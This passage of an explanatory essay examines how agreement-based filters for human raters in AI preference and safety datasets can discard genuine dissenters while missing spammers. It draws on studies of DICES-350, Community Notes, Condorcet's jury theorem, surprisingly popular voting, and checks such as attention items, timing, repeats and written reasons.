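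On the survey, no method was more accurate than removing no one, at any cut-off. On DICES-350, MACE and average kappa beat that baseline when they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and did best at 2% to 4%, or about three to five people. CrowdTruth soon fell below the baseline, as did random removal. Even a developer who knew that the pool contained 19 spammers and removed the 19 lowest scorers would probably have lost at least as many genuine raters as spammers.

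The filters also made the remaining answers more uniform. Fleisig and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same answer to an item and highest when the answers are evenly spread. All three methods tended to lower it, and CrowdTruth did so fastest. CrowdTruth also reduced the standard deviation of the answers in both datasets, while MACE and kappa reduced it only in the survey.

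Removing random answers also reduces variety, so less variety is not always a loss. A better test is whether filtering moves the data closer to what the genuine raters think. For each item, the researchers compared the average answer of the remaining raters with the average of everyone not marked as a spammer. The gap eventually widened under every method. On the survey, it hardly changed until about 5% of respondents had been removed, and then it grew. On DICES-350, it grew much faster with CrowdTruth than with the other methods.

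A filter can distort an average more than the spam it is meant to remove. If ten genuine raters score a response, seven giving it 1 and three giving it 3, their average is 1.6. Two spammers add a 1 and a 3, which raises the average only to 1.67. If a filter then removes two of the genuine raters who gave a 3 and misses both spammers, the average falls to 1.4, three times as far from the true value of 1.6 as the unfiltered average was.

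Removing under 5% of raters worked best because the few with the lowest scores included many of the spammers who behaved unusually. Beyond that point, further removals increasingly exclude genuine raters who disagree with the rest.

### Why spammers can score well

Most of the raters marked as spammers varied their answers about as much as genuine raters did and scored in the normal range. The minority who stood out, most clearly in DICES-350, gave nearly the same answer every time. Their answers were less random than those of honest raters, but agreement filters work best against people who answer at random.

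A rater who gives the same answer to every item can still have high agreement with others. Suppose that on every item 70% of genuine raters choose "safe" and 30% "unsafe", with different people in the minority each time. Someone who always clicks "safe" matches a random genuine rater on 70% of items. Two genuine raters match each other on only 58% (0.7² + 0.3²), so a cut-off based on raw agreement would remove genuine raters before the one who always clicks "safe".

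Fleisig and colleagues confirmed the difference with artificial spammers. All three methods were good at detecting spammers who answered at random. When the spammers always gave the dataset's most common answer, filtering with CrowdTruth or kappa did worse than removing nobody. MACE identified all of these spammers in DICES-350 but failed on the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer. MACE treated that answer as correct and therefore scored the spammers who always gave it as perfectly reliable.

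The result for kappa is odd, because a rater who always gives the same answer agrees with others exactly as often as chance predicts, and so should have a kappa of 0 and rank near the bottom. But kappa is undefined for two raters who both give the same constant answer, so the result may depend on how the software handled such pairs. Kappa was better at identifying the real spammers in DICES-350.

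CrowdTruth did better in an older study, Balayn and Bozzon's *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (2019), which applied it to toxicity ratings of 100,000 Wikipedia comments, with ten ratings per comment from a pool of about 3,500 people. Balayn and Bozzon checked by hand 60 raters with very high or very low scores. When they reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic, CrowdTruth's scores were typically within 0.1 of their own assessment on a scale from 0 to 1. With the original five-point ratings, the typical error was 0.56.

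The low scorers in the two-option version gave random labels, the kind of spam that CrowdTruth also caught in the later experiment. But Balayn and Bozzon found that CrowdTruth could not distinguish occasional mistakes from valid disagreement. They considered this tolerable because it left only 2.33% of raters in doubt. After they removed the spammers, only 10.5% of the remaining raters always sided with the majority.

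The 2025 experiment provides strong evidence that agreement filters can remove mostly genuine raters, but it used only two datasets, too few to show how often this happens. Neither dataset contains pairwise preferences, and nobody trained a reward model on the filtered ratings. The spam labels could also be wrong. They came from manual checks of several kinds of evidence, including attention tests and the answers themselves, so they may have favored methods that look only at answers.

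### An AI judge that sides with the smaller group

Some researchers propose agreement tests to decide when an AI judge may replace a human rater. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that draws three human ratings for each item and replaces one with the AI judge's rating. The test compares the mixed panel's agreement with the all-human panel's, using Krippendorff's alpha, and repeats this over many random samples. The judge passes if the results show with enough confidence that disagreement rises by less than 10%. For example, if the human panel has an alpha of 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40, and the mixed panel's alpha may fall to about 0.56.

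Omar and colleagues simulated pools of ten raters split into two groups, from nine against one to five against five. Each group had its own correct answer to every item, which its raters sometimes missed. An AI judge that followed the larger group usually passed, and could pass even if it made somewhat more mistakes than the humans. A judge that followed the smaller group rarely passed when that group was heavily outnumbered, even if it made fewer mistakes than the humans. The gap in pass rates closed as the groups approached equal size.

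The two-group model shows the same pattern. The simulation has a pool of raters and one candidate, and the researchers point out that nothing in it is specific to AI. A human applicant who had to pass the same test would face the same obstacle.

The researchers designed the test to preserve the judgment that raters share, so they do not regard this as a flaw. For projects meant to represent several perspectives, they recommend running the test separately within each group. They tried this on DICES-350, whose raters fall into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four AI models passed with the whole pool, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. Gemini-3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx raters.

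Those failures were narrow, and with 13 tests, a model is more likely to fail at least one by chance. The pool of 123 also appears to include the 19 people marked as spammers. The simulation is better evidence of how an agreement test treats a minority view, while the DICES-350 result shows that a model can pass with the whole pool but match one group less closely.

### Which groups would a filter remove?

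No published study appears to have measured which demographic groups lose the most raters to an agreement filter. The closest evidence concerns how well majority labels represent different people. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) calculated each rater's kappa with the majority label in datasets on hate speech, sentiment and emotion.

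The majority labels for joy represented most raters about equally well, but for disgust, 27 of 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority labels. Agreement was also very low for more than 450 of the 1,481 people who judged whether texts were positive or negative. If anything, these scores overstate agreement, because each majority label included the rater's own answer, which was one of only about four for most texts.

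Some of these low scores may not reflect a distinct point of view. The sentiment raters judged only about 40 texts each on average, so chance could have changed their scores a lot. The emotion raters judged more than 2,500 each, but "disgust" may have been a rare answer, which tends to lower kappa.

In the sentiment data, White raters had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black raters 0.37, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.03). Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. The published test implies about 2,390 observations, more than the number of raters, so the P value may be unreliable.

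A modest gap in average agreement can still lead to unequal exclusion at a cut-off. If scores in each group follow a bell curve with the spread that Prabhakaran and colleagues reported, a minimum kappa of 0.3 would remove about 40% of Black raters and 32% of White raters, so a Black rater would be about a quarter more likely to be excluded.

However, demographic group is a poor predictor of who disagrees. On DICES-350, Omar and colleagues found an agreement score (alpha) of 0.20 for the whole pool, while scores within groups ranged from 0.14 among White raters to 0.25 among Latinx raters. Since most groups agree internally about as little as the whole pool does, much of the disagreement is between people of the same background. A filter could therefore remove minority opinions from DICES-350 and leave the demographic balance nearly unchanged, and a developer who checked only that balance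 would miss the loss.

Researchers could make the missing measurement with DICES-350, which records demographics, spam marks and every individual rating. They could remove the raters with the lowest agreement and count how many genuine raters each demographic group lost.

### The rater filter on X

The studies so far applied filters to stored data or simulated ones. Community Notes, the crowd fact-checking system on the social network X, has used one on a public platform. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). An algorithm then explains each rating as a sum:

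rating ≈ overall level + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The last term accounts for the praise a note gets from its own side. A note appears publicly if its estimated helpfulness reaches about 0.4, which usually requires support from people with different viewpoints, not just a simple majority.

The system's own documentation, Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, explains how it filters raters. After a first round of scoring, each rater receives a score:

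rater score = (matches − 10 × abusive notes rated helpful) / valid ratings

A rating matches if it agrees with the note's final status, "Helpful" or "Not Helpful". It is valid only if it was made in the first 48 hours and before the rater could have known the outcome. Notes that never reach a clear status are left out. A rater's score is the share of their valid ratings that match. The second round excludes raters who score below 0.66 or have fewer than ten ratings. A rater with 30 valid ratings needs at least 20 matches to stay in.

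The filter compares raters with the outcome rather than with each other, so group size has a different effect than in the two-group model. A careful rater who makes mistakes on 5% of notes passes unless their view differs from the outcome on more than about 32% of the notes that count. Above that level, such raters fail whether their group makes up 2% of the pool or 10%. Growth helps a group's members pass only once the group is large enough to change the outcomes.

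Community Notes raters know about such rules and can adapt to them. In September 2022, the platform began requiring new contributors to build a record of agreement with final outcomes before they could write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings before and after October 1 of that year. The share of raters aligned with the smaller of two camps fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between shared viewpoint and favorable ratings fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial topics also attracted relatively fewer notes.

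Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as strategic conformity, meaning that raters anticipated the majority's verdict and moved toward it. In support, they found that the estimated viewpoints of people who had joined before the change shifted more than those of newcomers. But a weaker link between viewpoint and ratings could also mean that people judged notes more fairly, which was the platform's goal. Elon Musk also bought the company later that October, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the rule's effects from the takeover's.

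If the conformity is real, the number of raters a filter removes understates the filter's effect, because some dissenters stay in the pool but stop dissenting.

### When the filter stops working

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested the filter against sabotage. They ran X's published code on simulated data with 10,750 raters, about 1.8 million ratings and 20,000 notes whose true helpfulness they knew. Some raters were saboteurs, who gave low ratings to notes that deserved publication and rated the rest honestly.

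The filter removed most saboteurs when they made up less than about 10% of the pool. When they reached roughly 12% and sabotaged every good note they rated, the filter stopped working and only unhelpful notes appeared. Saboteurs who sabotaged good notes only about 70% of the time had to make up more than 20% of the pool to cause the same failure.

The breakdown occurred because the filter counts a rating as an error when it doesn't match the note's status. A few saboteurs cannot change that status, so their ratings count as errors and they lose their influence. With more saboteurs, good notes no longer earn the status "Helpful", and the saboteurs' ratings stop counting as errors. This happened with saboteurs making up far less than half the pool, probably because a note needs a clearly positive score to be published and a modest number of hostile ratings can pull it below that score.

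Saboteurs who targeted only notes with one political slant needed to make up about 20% of the pool to suppress all the helpful notes on that side. Notes on the other side were unaffected. When raters were polarized or chose notes mainly by slant, as little as 5% of the pool could be enough to suppress nine in ten of the targeted notes.

The exact percentages depend on the simulation's assumptions. Truong and colleagues ran each combination in the 12% experiment only once, and the algorithm failed to publish 30% to 40% of helpful notes even without saboteurs or polarization. The mechanism applies beyond this simulation, because any filter that scores raters against a consensus they help produce will reinforce the existing consensus. Such a filter protects honest raters from saboteurs as long as honest raters control the outcome, but it treats saboteurs' ratings as accurate once they gain control.

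The simulation did not include a minority that was right when most raters were wrong, but the filter would treat such a group the same way it treats a few saboteurs.

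## When is the dissenting minority right?

What it means for a dissenting rater to be right depends on the item. A fact-checker can settle whether a response gives the wrong date. Whether a phrase is a coded insult is also a matter of fact, but people who have heard it used are better placed to judge. When two responses give sensible but opposite advice about a family quarrel, preferring either one may be defensible.

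### Items with several acceptable answers

Even a question about a date can have more than one defensible answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia itself dates from 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A rater could reasonably answer 1957 or 1963, while 1948 is wrong on either reading. If a dataset stores 1957 as the only correct answer, 1963 and 1948 are both counted as errors.

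The independence question is only an illustration. In the study itself, 20 Malaysians judged AI responses to 107 prompts about matters such as religion, language and work. Three participants saw each prompt with three responses and marked each response separately as acceptable or not. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), two or more responses had majority support, meaning that at least two of the three participants accepted each one. One prompt concerned the use of Malay, the national language, in a private company. All three participants accepted a pragmatic response, and two also accepted one that discussed the tension between national identity and business norms. A developer who kept only the most widely accepted response would lose the second one.

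The 79% figure is weaker evidence of cultural differences than it seems. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support. The figure may therefore reflect how readily participants accepted responses in general. The sample was also small, and Chua and colleagues do not present it as representative of Malaysia. Participants' written reasons are better evidence that the less popular responses had merit.

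The study also found that in 70% of cases, a participant accepted more than one response to the same prompt. When two such participants have to pick the better of two responses, they may choose differently even though both would accept either one. An agreement score counts this the same as a disagreement in which one rater missed a serious error.

Philosophers dispute whether moral questions have correct answers. In politics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the real problem is often that the question is ambiguous. Voters in a presidential election, for example, may not know whether to choose the candidate who would best serve the public good or the one who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. A rater asked which response is "better" faces a similar problem.

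### Condorcet's jury theorem

For questions that do have a correct answer, the classic argument for trusting the majority is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group that votes on two possible answers, one of which is correct. Every member must have the same chance of being right, and it must be above 50%. Their errors must also be independent, so that one person's mistake does not make another's more likely. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches 100%.

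Suppose five raters are each right on 80% of items. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

all five right: 0.8⁵ = 32.8%

four right: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 41.0%

three right: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 20.5%

Together, these come to 94%. The 5 and the 10 count the different sets of raters who could be right.

The raters split four to one with the majority right on 41.0% of all items, as shown above, and with the lone dissenter right on 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴ = 0.64%. The dissenter is therefore right in 0.64 / (40.96 + 0.64) = 1.5% of these splits. If a developer deleted every lone dissenting rating, about one in 65 of the deleted ratings would be correct.

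List (2002), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, discusses Condorcet's general formula for a vote of h against k, where p is each person's chance of being right:

P(majority right) = p^(h−k) / (p^(h−k) + (1 − p)^(h−k))

The probability that the majority is right depends on the vote only through the margin, h − k, so a vote of 51 to 48 is as trustworthy as a vote of 4 to 1, and a vote of 507 to 493 is more trustworthy than a unanimous vote of 12. This sounds wrong mainly because real voters rarely meet the theorem's conditions. The formula also assumes that both answers are equally likely before the vote and that voters recognize each of them equally well.

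### When raters make the same mistake

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Raters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they work from the same evidence and often share a language and a way of thinking. A falsehood stated in confident, well-organized prose will probably fool many of them.

Now suppose that 10% of items are misleading, so that each rater has only a 20% chance of getting them right. On the other 90%, raters are still right 80% of the time. Four-to-one splits are equally common on both kinds of item, at 41.6%, but a different side is usually right:

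dissenter alone right, ordinary items: 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴ = 0.64%

dissenter alone right, misleading items: 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ = 40.96%

dissenter alone right, all items: 0.9 × 0.64% + 0.1 × 40.96% = 4.67%

Dividing 4.67 by 41.6 gives 11%, about seven times the earlier figure. A small part of the increase comes from the raters' lower overall accuracy, now 74% instead of 80%. If five raters were each right 74% of the time and made independent errors, a lone dissenter would be right in only 4% of four-to-one splits. Most of the increase comes from raters making mistakes on the same items.

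Dissent is therefore usually an error when raters make mistakes independently, but shared mistakes make discarding it harmful. If a developer deletes the dissenting rating from 1,000 four-to-one splits in this example, about 888 of the deleted ratings are wrong and 112 are right. For those 112 items, the dataset then shows all four remaining raters agreeing on the wrong answer.

How often the lone dissenter is right depends heavily on the share of misleading items, which is only an assumption here. The dissenter is right 3.5% of the time if 2% of items mislead people, and 26% of the time if 25% do.

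Hiring more raters does not guarantee that the majority is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a newer jury theorem that allows for misleading evidence. Under this theorem, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, but its accuracy levels off below 100%. If the evidence is misleading on 10% of items, the limit is 90%, even with a million raters. When 100 raters split 80 to 20, Condorcet's formula puts the minority's chance of being right at practically zero, but with 10% misleading items it is 10%.

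Shared mistakes can also give the most accurate rater the lowest agreement score. Suppose one expert is right on 80% of both ordinary and misleading items, while the other raters average 74% overall. The expert agrees with another rater on 68% of ordinary items but only 32% of misleading ones, or 64% overall. The others agree with each other on 68% of all items. A developer who removes the rater with the lowest agreement would therefore remove the expert first.

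### Errors that most people miss

Minority reports are especially valuable when an error is easy to overlook but hard to imagine. Suppose that 10% of responses contain a subtle falsehood. Each rater notices it 30% of the time, and wrongly reports a falsehood in 2% of sound responses. With five independent raters, the probabilities are:

| Raters who report a falsehood | Majority's answer | Chance that there is one |
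|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | No falsehood | 2% |
| 1 of 5 | No falsehood | 30% |
| 2 of 5 | No falsehood | 90% |

When two raters report a falsehood and three do not, the two are right nine times out of ten. Condorcet's formula fails here because raters are much better at recognizing accurate responses than false ones. Since each rater spots fewer than half the falsehoods, a larger panel would be even less likely to find them by majority vote.

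With five raters, the majority catches only 16% of the falsehoods. A developer who checks every response that at least one rater reported would catch 83% of them, though roughly half of the checks would be false alarms.

The detection rates are invented, but the situation is realistic, since some of the disagreements Zhang and colleagues sampled involved faults of this kind.

### The "surprisingly popular" answer

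Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a way to identify wrong majorities without checking every item. They ask each person for their own answer and for the percentage of others they expect to give each answer. They then select the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

The main example in "A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem" is the statement that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most respondents said yes, probably because they knew it as a large, historic city in that state. The capital is actually Harrisburg. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, and those who said no expected to be in the minority. The share who said yes was lower than the average prediction, so "no" was the surprisingly popular answer.

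Asking people how confident they are does not solve the problem, because in this case both sides were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues also proved that no method based only on votes and confidence can always find the right answer. Their proof compares two simplified models, one for Philadelphia and one for the true statement that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
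|---|---|---|
| Share who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Only the predictions differ between the two questions. In the model, respondents know roughly how many yes votes to expect if the statement is true and how many if it is false. For Philadelphia, they expect 95% if it is true and 67% if it is false. They do not know whether it is true, so their predictions fall between the two figures, and the actual 67% is lower than they predict. For Columbia, they expect 67% if the statement is true and 17% if it is false, so the same 67% is higher than they predict.

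The researchers tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals and 14% for general knowledge.

The art results show how a majority vote can be less accurate than the average voter. When shown a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of correctly pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, so most guessed low. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

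These gains may not carry over to preference data. Many of the test questions were unusually misleading. The statements about capitals always named the state's largest city, and the researchers chose general knowledge questions that majorities in earlier trials had answered wrongly about half the time. The panels also had at least a dozen people, while preference datasets often have one to five raters per item. With five raters, one vote changes the result by 20 percentage points, so it is hard to tell whether an answer is really more popular than predicted.

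Only the general knowledge study recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where many researchers also find raters. On 81% of its questions, the average prediction was between 40% and 60%, so the method had little opportunity to overturn the majority.

Respondents also have to be honest. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) points out that the original method assumes people do not act strategically. Someone who wants an answer to win can predict that few others will choose it, which makes its actual support look surprisingly high. Prelec and colleagues suggest rewarding people so that honesty is their best strategy. But even honest respondents cannot find the truth if the evidence misleads all of them. And if a question has no correct answer, a surprisingly popular choice shows only that people underestimated its support.

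Later researchers have adapted the method to rankings, which are closer to preference data. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) collects a ranking and a single prediction about the majority's view from each person. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) reduces the work further by using only partial rankings. However, dividing voters into experts and everyone else may not be enough, since *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models* (2024) reports that real datasets need more than two groups.

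### Statements about a minority

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue in *When the Majority is Wrong* that if a statement may demean a demographic group, members of that group are usually well suited to judge whether it is harmful. It would affect them most, and they probably have the most relevant experience.

But few of them may be among the raters. If a group makes up 5% of the pool, five randomly chosen raters will include nobody from that group 77% of the time. Its members will form a majority of the five on only about 0.1% of items.

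The researchers used a dataset of more than 100,000 online comments, each rated by five people from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive). The raters had also given their demographic details and answered questions about their experiences online. The team trained one language model to identify the groups that a comment targeted and another to predict how each rater would score it. A baseline model with no information about the raters was off by 0.76 points when predicting the average rating from members of the targeted groups, while the new model was off by 0.59, a 22% improvement.

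The system can therefore flag comments on which the targeted group probably disagrees with the majority. But in a sample of 100 comments, it identified exactly the right groups only 58% of the time. Fleisig and colleagues stress that opinions vary within each group, and that predicting people's views is no substitute for recruiting them as raters.

The researchers measured success by how well they predicted the minority's ratings, so the experiment does not show that the minority was right. Their claim that the majority can be wrong rests on the argument about who is best placed to judge. That argument is strongest for coded insults, whose meaning outsiders may not know. It is weaker for deciding whether a platform should allow a crude joke, because that decision also affects other people.

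Better-informed raters sometimes find less to object to. The paper cites Waseem's finding that inexperienced raters were more likely than experienced ones to label posts as hate speech. Sap and colleagues found that raters were less likely to consider a text offensive if they knew it was in African American English. A knowledgeable dissenter may therefore be defending a text the majority has misunderstood.

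### Mill's argument and the cost of checking

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society should hear dissenting opinions even if most of them are wrong. An unpopular opinion may be true, and those who silence it lose the chance to correct their own mistake. They may feel certain, but people in every age have been certain of things that later generations rejected. Mill thought people need to hear false opinions too, because they forget the reasons for a true belief when nobody challenges it. He added that the truth is often divided between opposing opinions.

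Mill accepted that people have to act on their judgment even though it may be wrong, but he saw a great difference between relying on an opinion that has survived open criticism and forbidding the criticism. By the same logic, a developer can reasonably train a model on the majority's answers. But if the developer deletes the dissenting ratings first, the remaining agreement is not evidence that those answers are right.

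Mill also observed that when people trust "the world", they usually mean the small part of it they know. Rater consensus is likewise limited to the people a company happened to hire.

His argument does not fully apply to ratings, since he was writing about public debate, where people give reasons and can change each other's minds. A rating usually comes without reasons, so nobody learns much from a mistaken one. Removing a rater from a dataset also doesn't stop that person from speaking in public.

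A developer with a limited budget has a stronger objection, which is that checking dissent uses money that could pay for more ratings or for specialists. The example with 10% misleading items supports this:

| Split among five raters | Share of items | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 33% | 10% |
| 4 to 1 | 42% | 11% |
| 3 to 2 | 26% | 26% |

A lone dissenter only slightly raises the chance that the majority is wrong, because on misleading items all five raters choose the wrong label almost as often as four of the five do. If the developer checks 1,000 four-to-one splits, about 112 of the majority labels will be wrong, compared with 101 among 1,000 unanimous items. Checking 1,000 three-to-two splits would cost the same and find more than twice as many errors.

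But some lone dissenters deserve more attention than others. In the example of subtle falsehoods, a single report raises the chance of an error from 2% to 30%, which may well justify a check. A rater's record can also help. The expert who was right on 80% of both kinds of item is right in 32% of their lone dissents, compared with 11% for a lone dissenter on a panel without an expert. If a developer checks 20 such dissents from each rater, the expert will be right in about six and a typical rater in about two. Twenty checks will not always reveal the difference, but they give better evidence of expertise than an agreement score. Repeating items can show whether a rater's view is stable, but not whether it is correct.

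The budget argument is also a better reason to leave dissent unchecked than to delete it. The developer has already paid for the ratings, and storing them costs almost nothing. Even if the developer trains the current model only on majority labels, it can keep the dissenting ratings and return to them when a fact-check or user complaint suggests that the majority was wrong.

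## Can careless raters be found without measuring agreement?

An agreement score cannot distinguish Carla, who tosses a coin, from Dov, who reads every pair and often disagrees with other raters. Developers can tell them apart by checking each rater's answers against the task or against that rater's other answers. These checks don't use other raters' answers, although some of them still penalize unusual opinions.

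### Items with a known answer

An attention check is an item so easy that anyone who looks at it should give the expected answer. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, used such checks to build DIVE, a dataset in which people from 30 demographic groups judged how harmful 1,000 AI-generated images were. Each rater saw about 50 images with the prompts that produced them. Five harmless pairs, such as a photo of an Irish dog with a prompt asking for one, served as checks, and the expected answer was "Not at all harmful".

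A rater who picks at random among the five levels of harm passes all five checks about once in 3,000 attempts, but one who always clicks "Not at all harmful" passes every time. To catch raters who always do this, Rastogi and colleagues also flagged anyone who chose "Not harmful" more than 35 times.

This second rule can flag honest raters who consider few images harmful. Reviewers trained in safety policy judged only 24% of the same images unsafe. A DIVE rater who agreed with them on every image would call about 38 of 50 images harmless, which is enough to trigger the flag.

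Developers can avoid this problem by using checks with different correct answers, so that no single answer passes them all. For comparisons, they can plant an obvious factual error in one response. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes another option, showing raters two identical responses to see whether they notice.

Easy checks miss raters who recognize them and rush through everything else. Harder checks can remove honest raters if the "known" answer is incomplete, for example, if a developer accepts only 1957 as the year of Malaysia's independence. The more judgment a check requires, the more it measures agreement with the developer.

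### Time spent

Rastogi and colleagues also flagged anyone who finished in under 20 minutes, or about 22 seconds per image. The average time was 37 minutes. A minimum total time catches people who click straight through but misses those who leave the page open while doing something else. It can also wrongly flag fast readers and people who have done similar work before.

Time limits for single items are more precise. In *XPASS-VIS*, Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate the beauty of artworks, fashion photos and one-minute landscape videos. After trying the task themselves, they set minimum times of 10 seconds for an image and 30 seconds for a video. They deleted 3,254 responses that were too fast. They excluded a rater for speed only if more than a fifth of that person's responses in any category were too fast, so an honest rater who hurried a few times lost only those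 ratings.

A developer can also intervene while the rater is still working. In *VEATIC*, Ren, Ortega and colleagues (2023) asked 192 people to track a film character's emotions by moving a pointer. If the pointer stayed still for more than 10 seconds, the screen flashed a reminder. The reminder was barely a burden for honest raters, even when the character's mood had not changed. Ren and colleagues also measured agreement, and found one rater whose scores correlated below 0.2 with everyone else's. They kept that rater so as not to lose an alternative view.

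### Asking the same question twice

Repeated items test whether raters agree with themselves. In the two-group model, where careful raters slip on 5% of items and careless ones on 15%, self-agreement depends only on how often a person slips:

| Rater | Agreement with others | Agreement with self |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, majority view | 86.9% | 90.5% |
| Careless, majority view | 78.7% | 74.5% |
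| Careful, minority view | 69.8% | 90.5% |
| Careless, minority view | 65.4% | 74.5% |
| Tosses a coin | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Careful dissenters now score as high as careful members of the majority. The scores are less clear-cut with few repeats. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, with at least 20 other items before each repeat so that people don't just remember their first answer. With 20 repeats and a pass mark of 15 matches, about 1% of careful raters fail and 2% of raters who answer at random pass. But 60% of the careless raters in the table also pass, so a short test mainly catches people who answer at random.

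Repeating questions does not catch a rater who gives the same answer to everything, since that rater is consistent. If the task is to compare two responses, swapping their order the second time exposes a rater who always clicks the first one, because they will contradict themselves on every repeat.

Hayashi and colleagues combined several tests. They showed each rater 36 of about 650 items twice to check whether the scores were consistent. They excluded raters whose two scores differed unusually widely, who gave nearly the same score to everything, or who often rated too fast. For the first two tests, the limit was 2.5 standard deviations above the average in any of the three categories. The tests reduced the pool from 145 raters to 129.

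Even if none of the 145 raters were careless, about five would exceed at least one of the six limits by chance, assuming that scores followed a bell curve and the tests were independent. Someone who honestly found most of the fashion photos equally attractive could be among them.

Among the 129 raters who remained, a person's first and second scores correlated at 0.57 to 0.59. Agreement between different people, on a related measure, was only 0.19 to 0.24. The two measures are not fully comparable, because the second also counts one person's consistently higher scores as disagreement. Still, the gap suggests that many raters had stable tastes that others did not share, so an agreement cut-off could have removed them.

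Difficult items can make careful people look unreliable. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026), experts sorted sentences into categories and, when shown a sentence again, gave it the same label about 71% to 90% of the time. Most of the changes involved complex sentences that fit more than one category. A 75% cut-off for consistency would have removed at least one expert.

People may also change their answers because they have learned something. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes two raters who scored the same texts again. Their second scores matched each other better than they matched either person's first scores, and changed most on the disputed texts. The raters may have come to understand the task better, but a repeat test would have counted these changes against them, so such tests are fairest when they use clear items.

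Some developers combine both kinds of agreement in one score. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) presents software that lets the user choose how much weight self-agreement gets. In a simple weighted average of the table's columns, the careful dissenter ranks above the careless majority member only if self-agreement gets more than about 36% of the weight.

Repeating items to check a rater's consistency can also miss people who hand the work to a chatbot, because a chatbot can be consistent too. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), an AI model's labels stayed highly consistent when researchers repeated the same prompt.

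### Answers that contradict each other

A coherence check compares answers to different questions that should fit together. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) asked raters to compare images from two versions of an AI system, one given the original prompts and the other given the same words in scrambled order. Raters estimated the percentage chance that the first version was better and, separately, the chance that the second was better. The two numbers should total 100. They excluded anyone whose total exceeded 110 in any of four comparisons.

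The researchers recruited 60 people and kept 29. The 31 they excluded had failed the coherence check, were not native English speakers, or had submitted more than once. In a similar experiment with stories, the language and repeat-submission rules removed 10 of 100 people. At the same rate, those rules would have removed six people here, and the coherence check would have removed about 25 of the remaining 54, or nearly half.

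The check catches most people who answer at random, since someone who picks every number at random between 0 and 100 has a 13% chance of passing all four comparisons. But someone who always answers 50 without looking at the images passes every time. So does someone who answers 20 and 20, because the rule sets no lower limit.

It can also fail honest raters who estimate roughly. If a rater's totals average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, each total has about a 16% chance of exceeding 110, so about half of these raters would fail at least once in four comparisons. Others may misunderstand the question. A person who likes both systems might answer 70 and 70 to mean that both are good.

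Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe the filter as removing people with a poor understanding of probability, which is different from carelessness. Raters preferred the unscrambled prompts on average even before filtering, and filtering made that preference stronger, so a developer who only wanted to know which system people preferred could have kept everyone.

### Written reasons

Raters' reasons are the most direct way to tell Dov from Carla, because Dov can point to something in the responses. DIVE raters could add comments, and Rastogi and colleagues flagged anyone who wrote fewer than two. Reviewers read the submissions of everyone flagged and asked whether apparent mistakes were reasonable, for example because the person had chosen "Unsure" or explained the answer. Substantive comments could also persuade them to keep a rater, which the other checks could not do.

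The reviewers also looked for repetitive patterns and for kinds of harm that made no sense for the image. Before this stage, the team had used a simpler rule to mark 20 people as low quality because they skipped too many items. The team had recruited 23 to 25 people from each of the 30 groups, or at least 690 in total, and used 637 in its main analysis. At least 53 people therefore dropped out or failed one of the stages.

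Short or missing comments do not prove carelessness, since some honest raters write slowly, are working in a second language or think the answer is obvious. Fluent comments are weaker evidence of care than they used to be, because a chatbot can write a plausible reason for any rating. Reading comments also takes time, so it is more practical for a few doubtful cases than for the whole pool.

### Ratings without a stable preference

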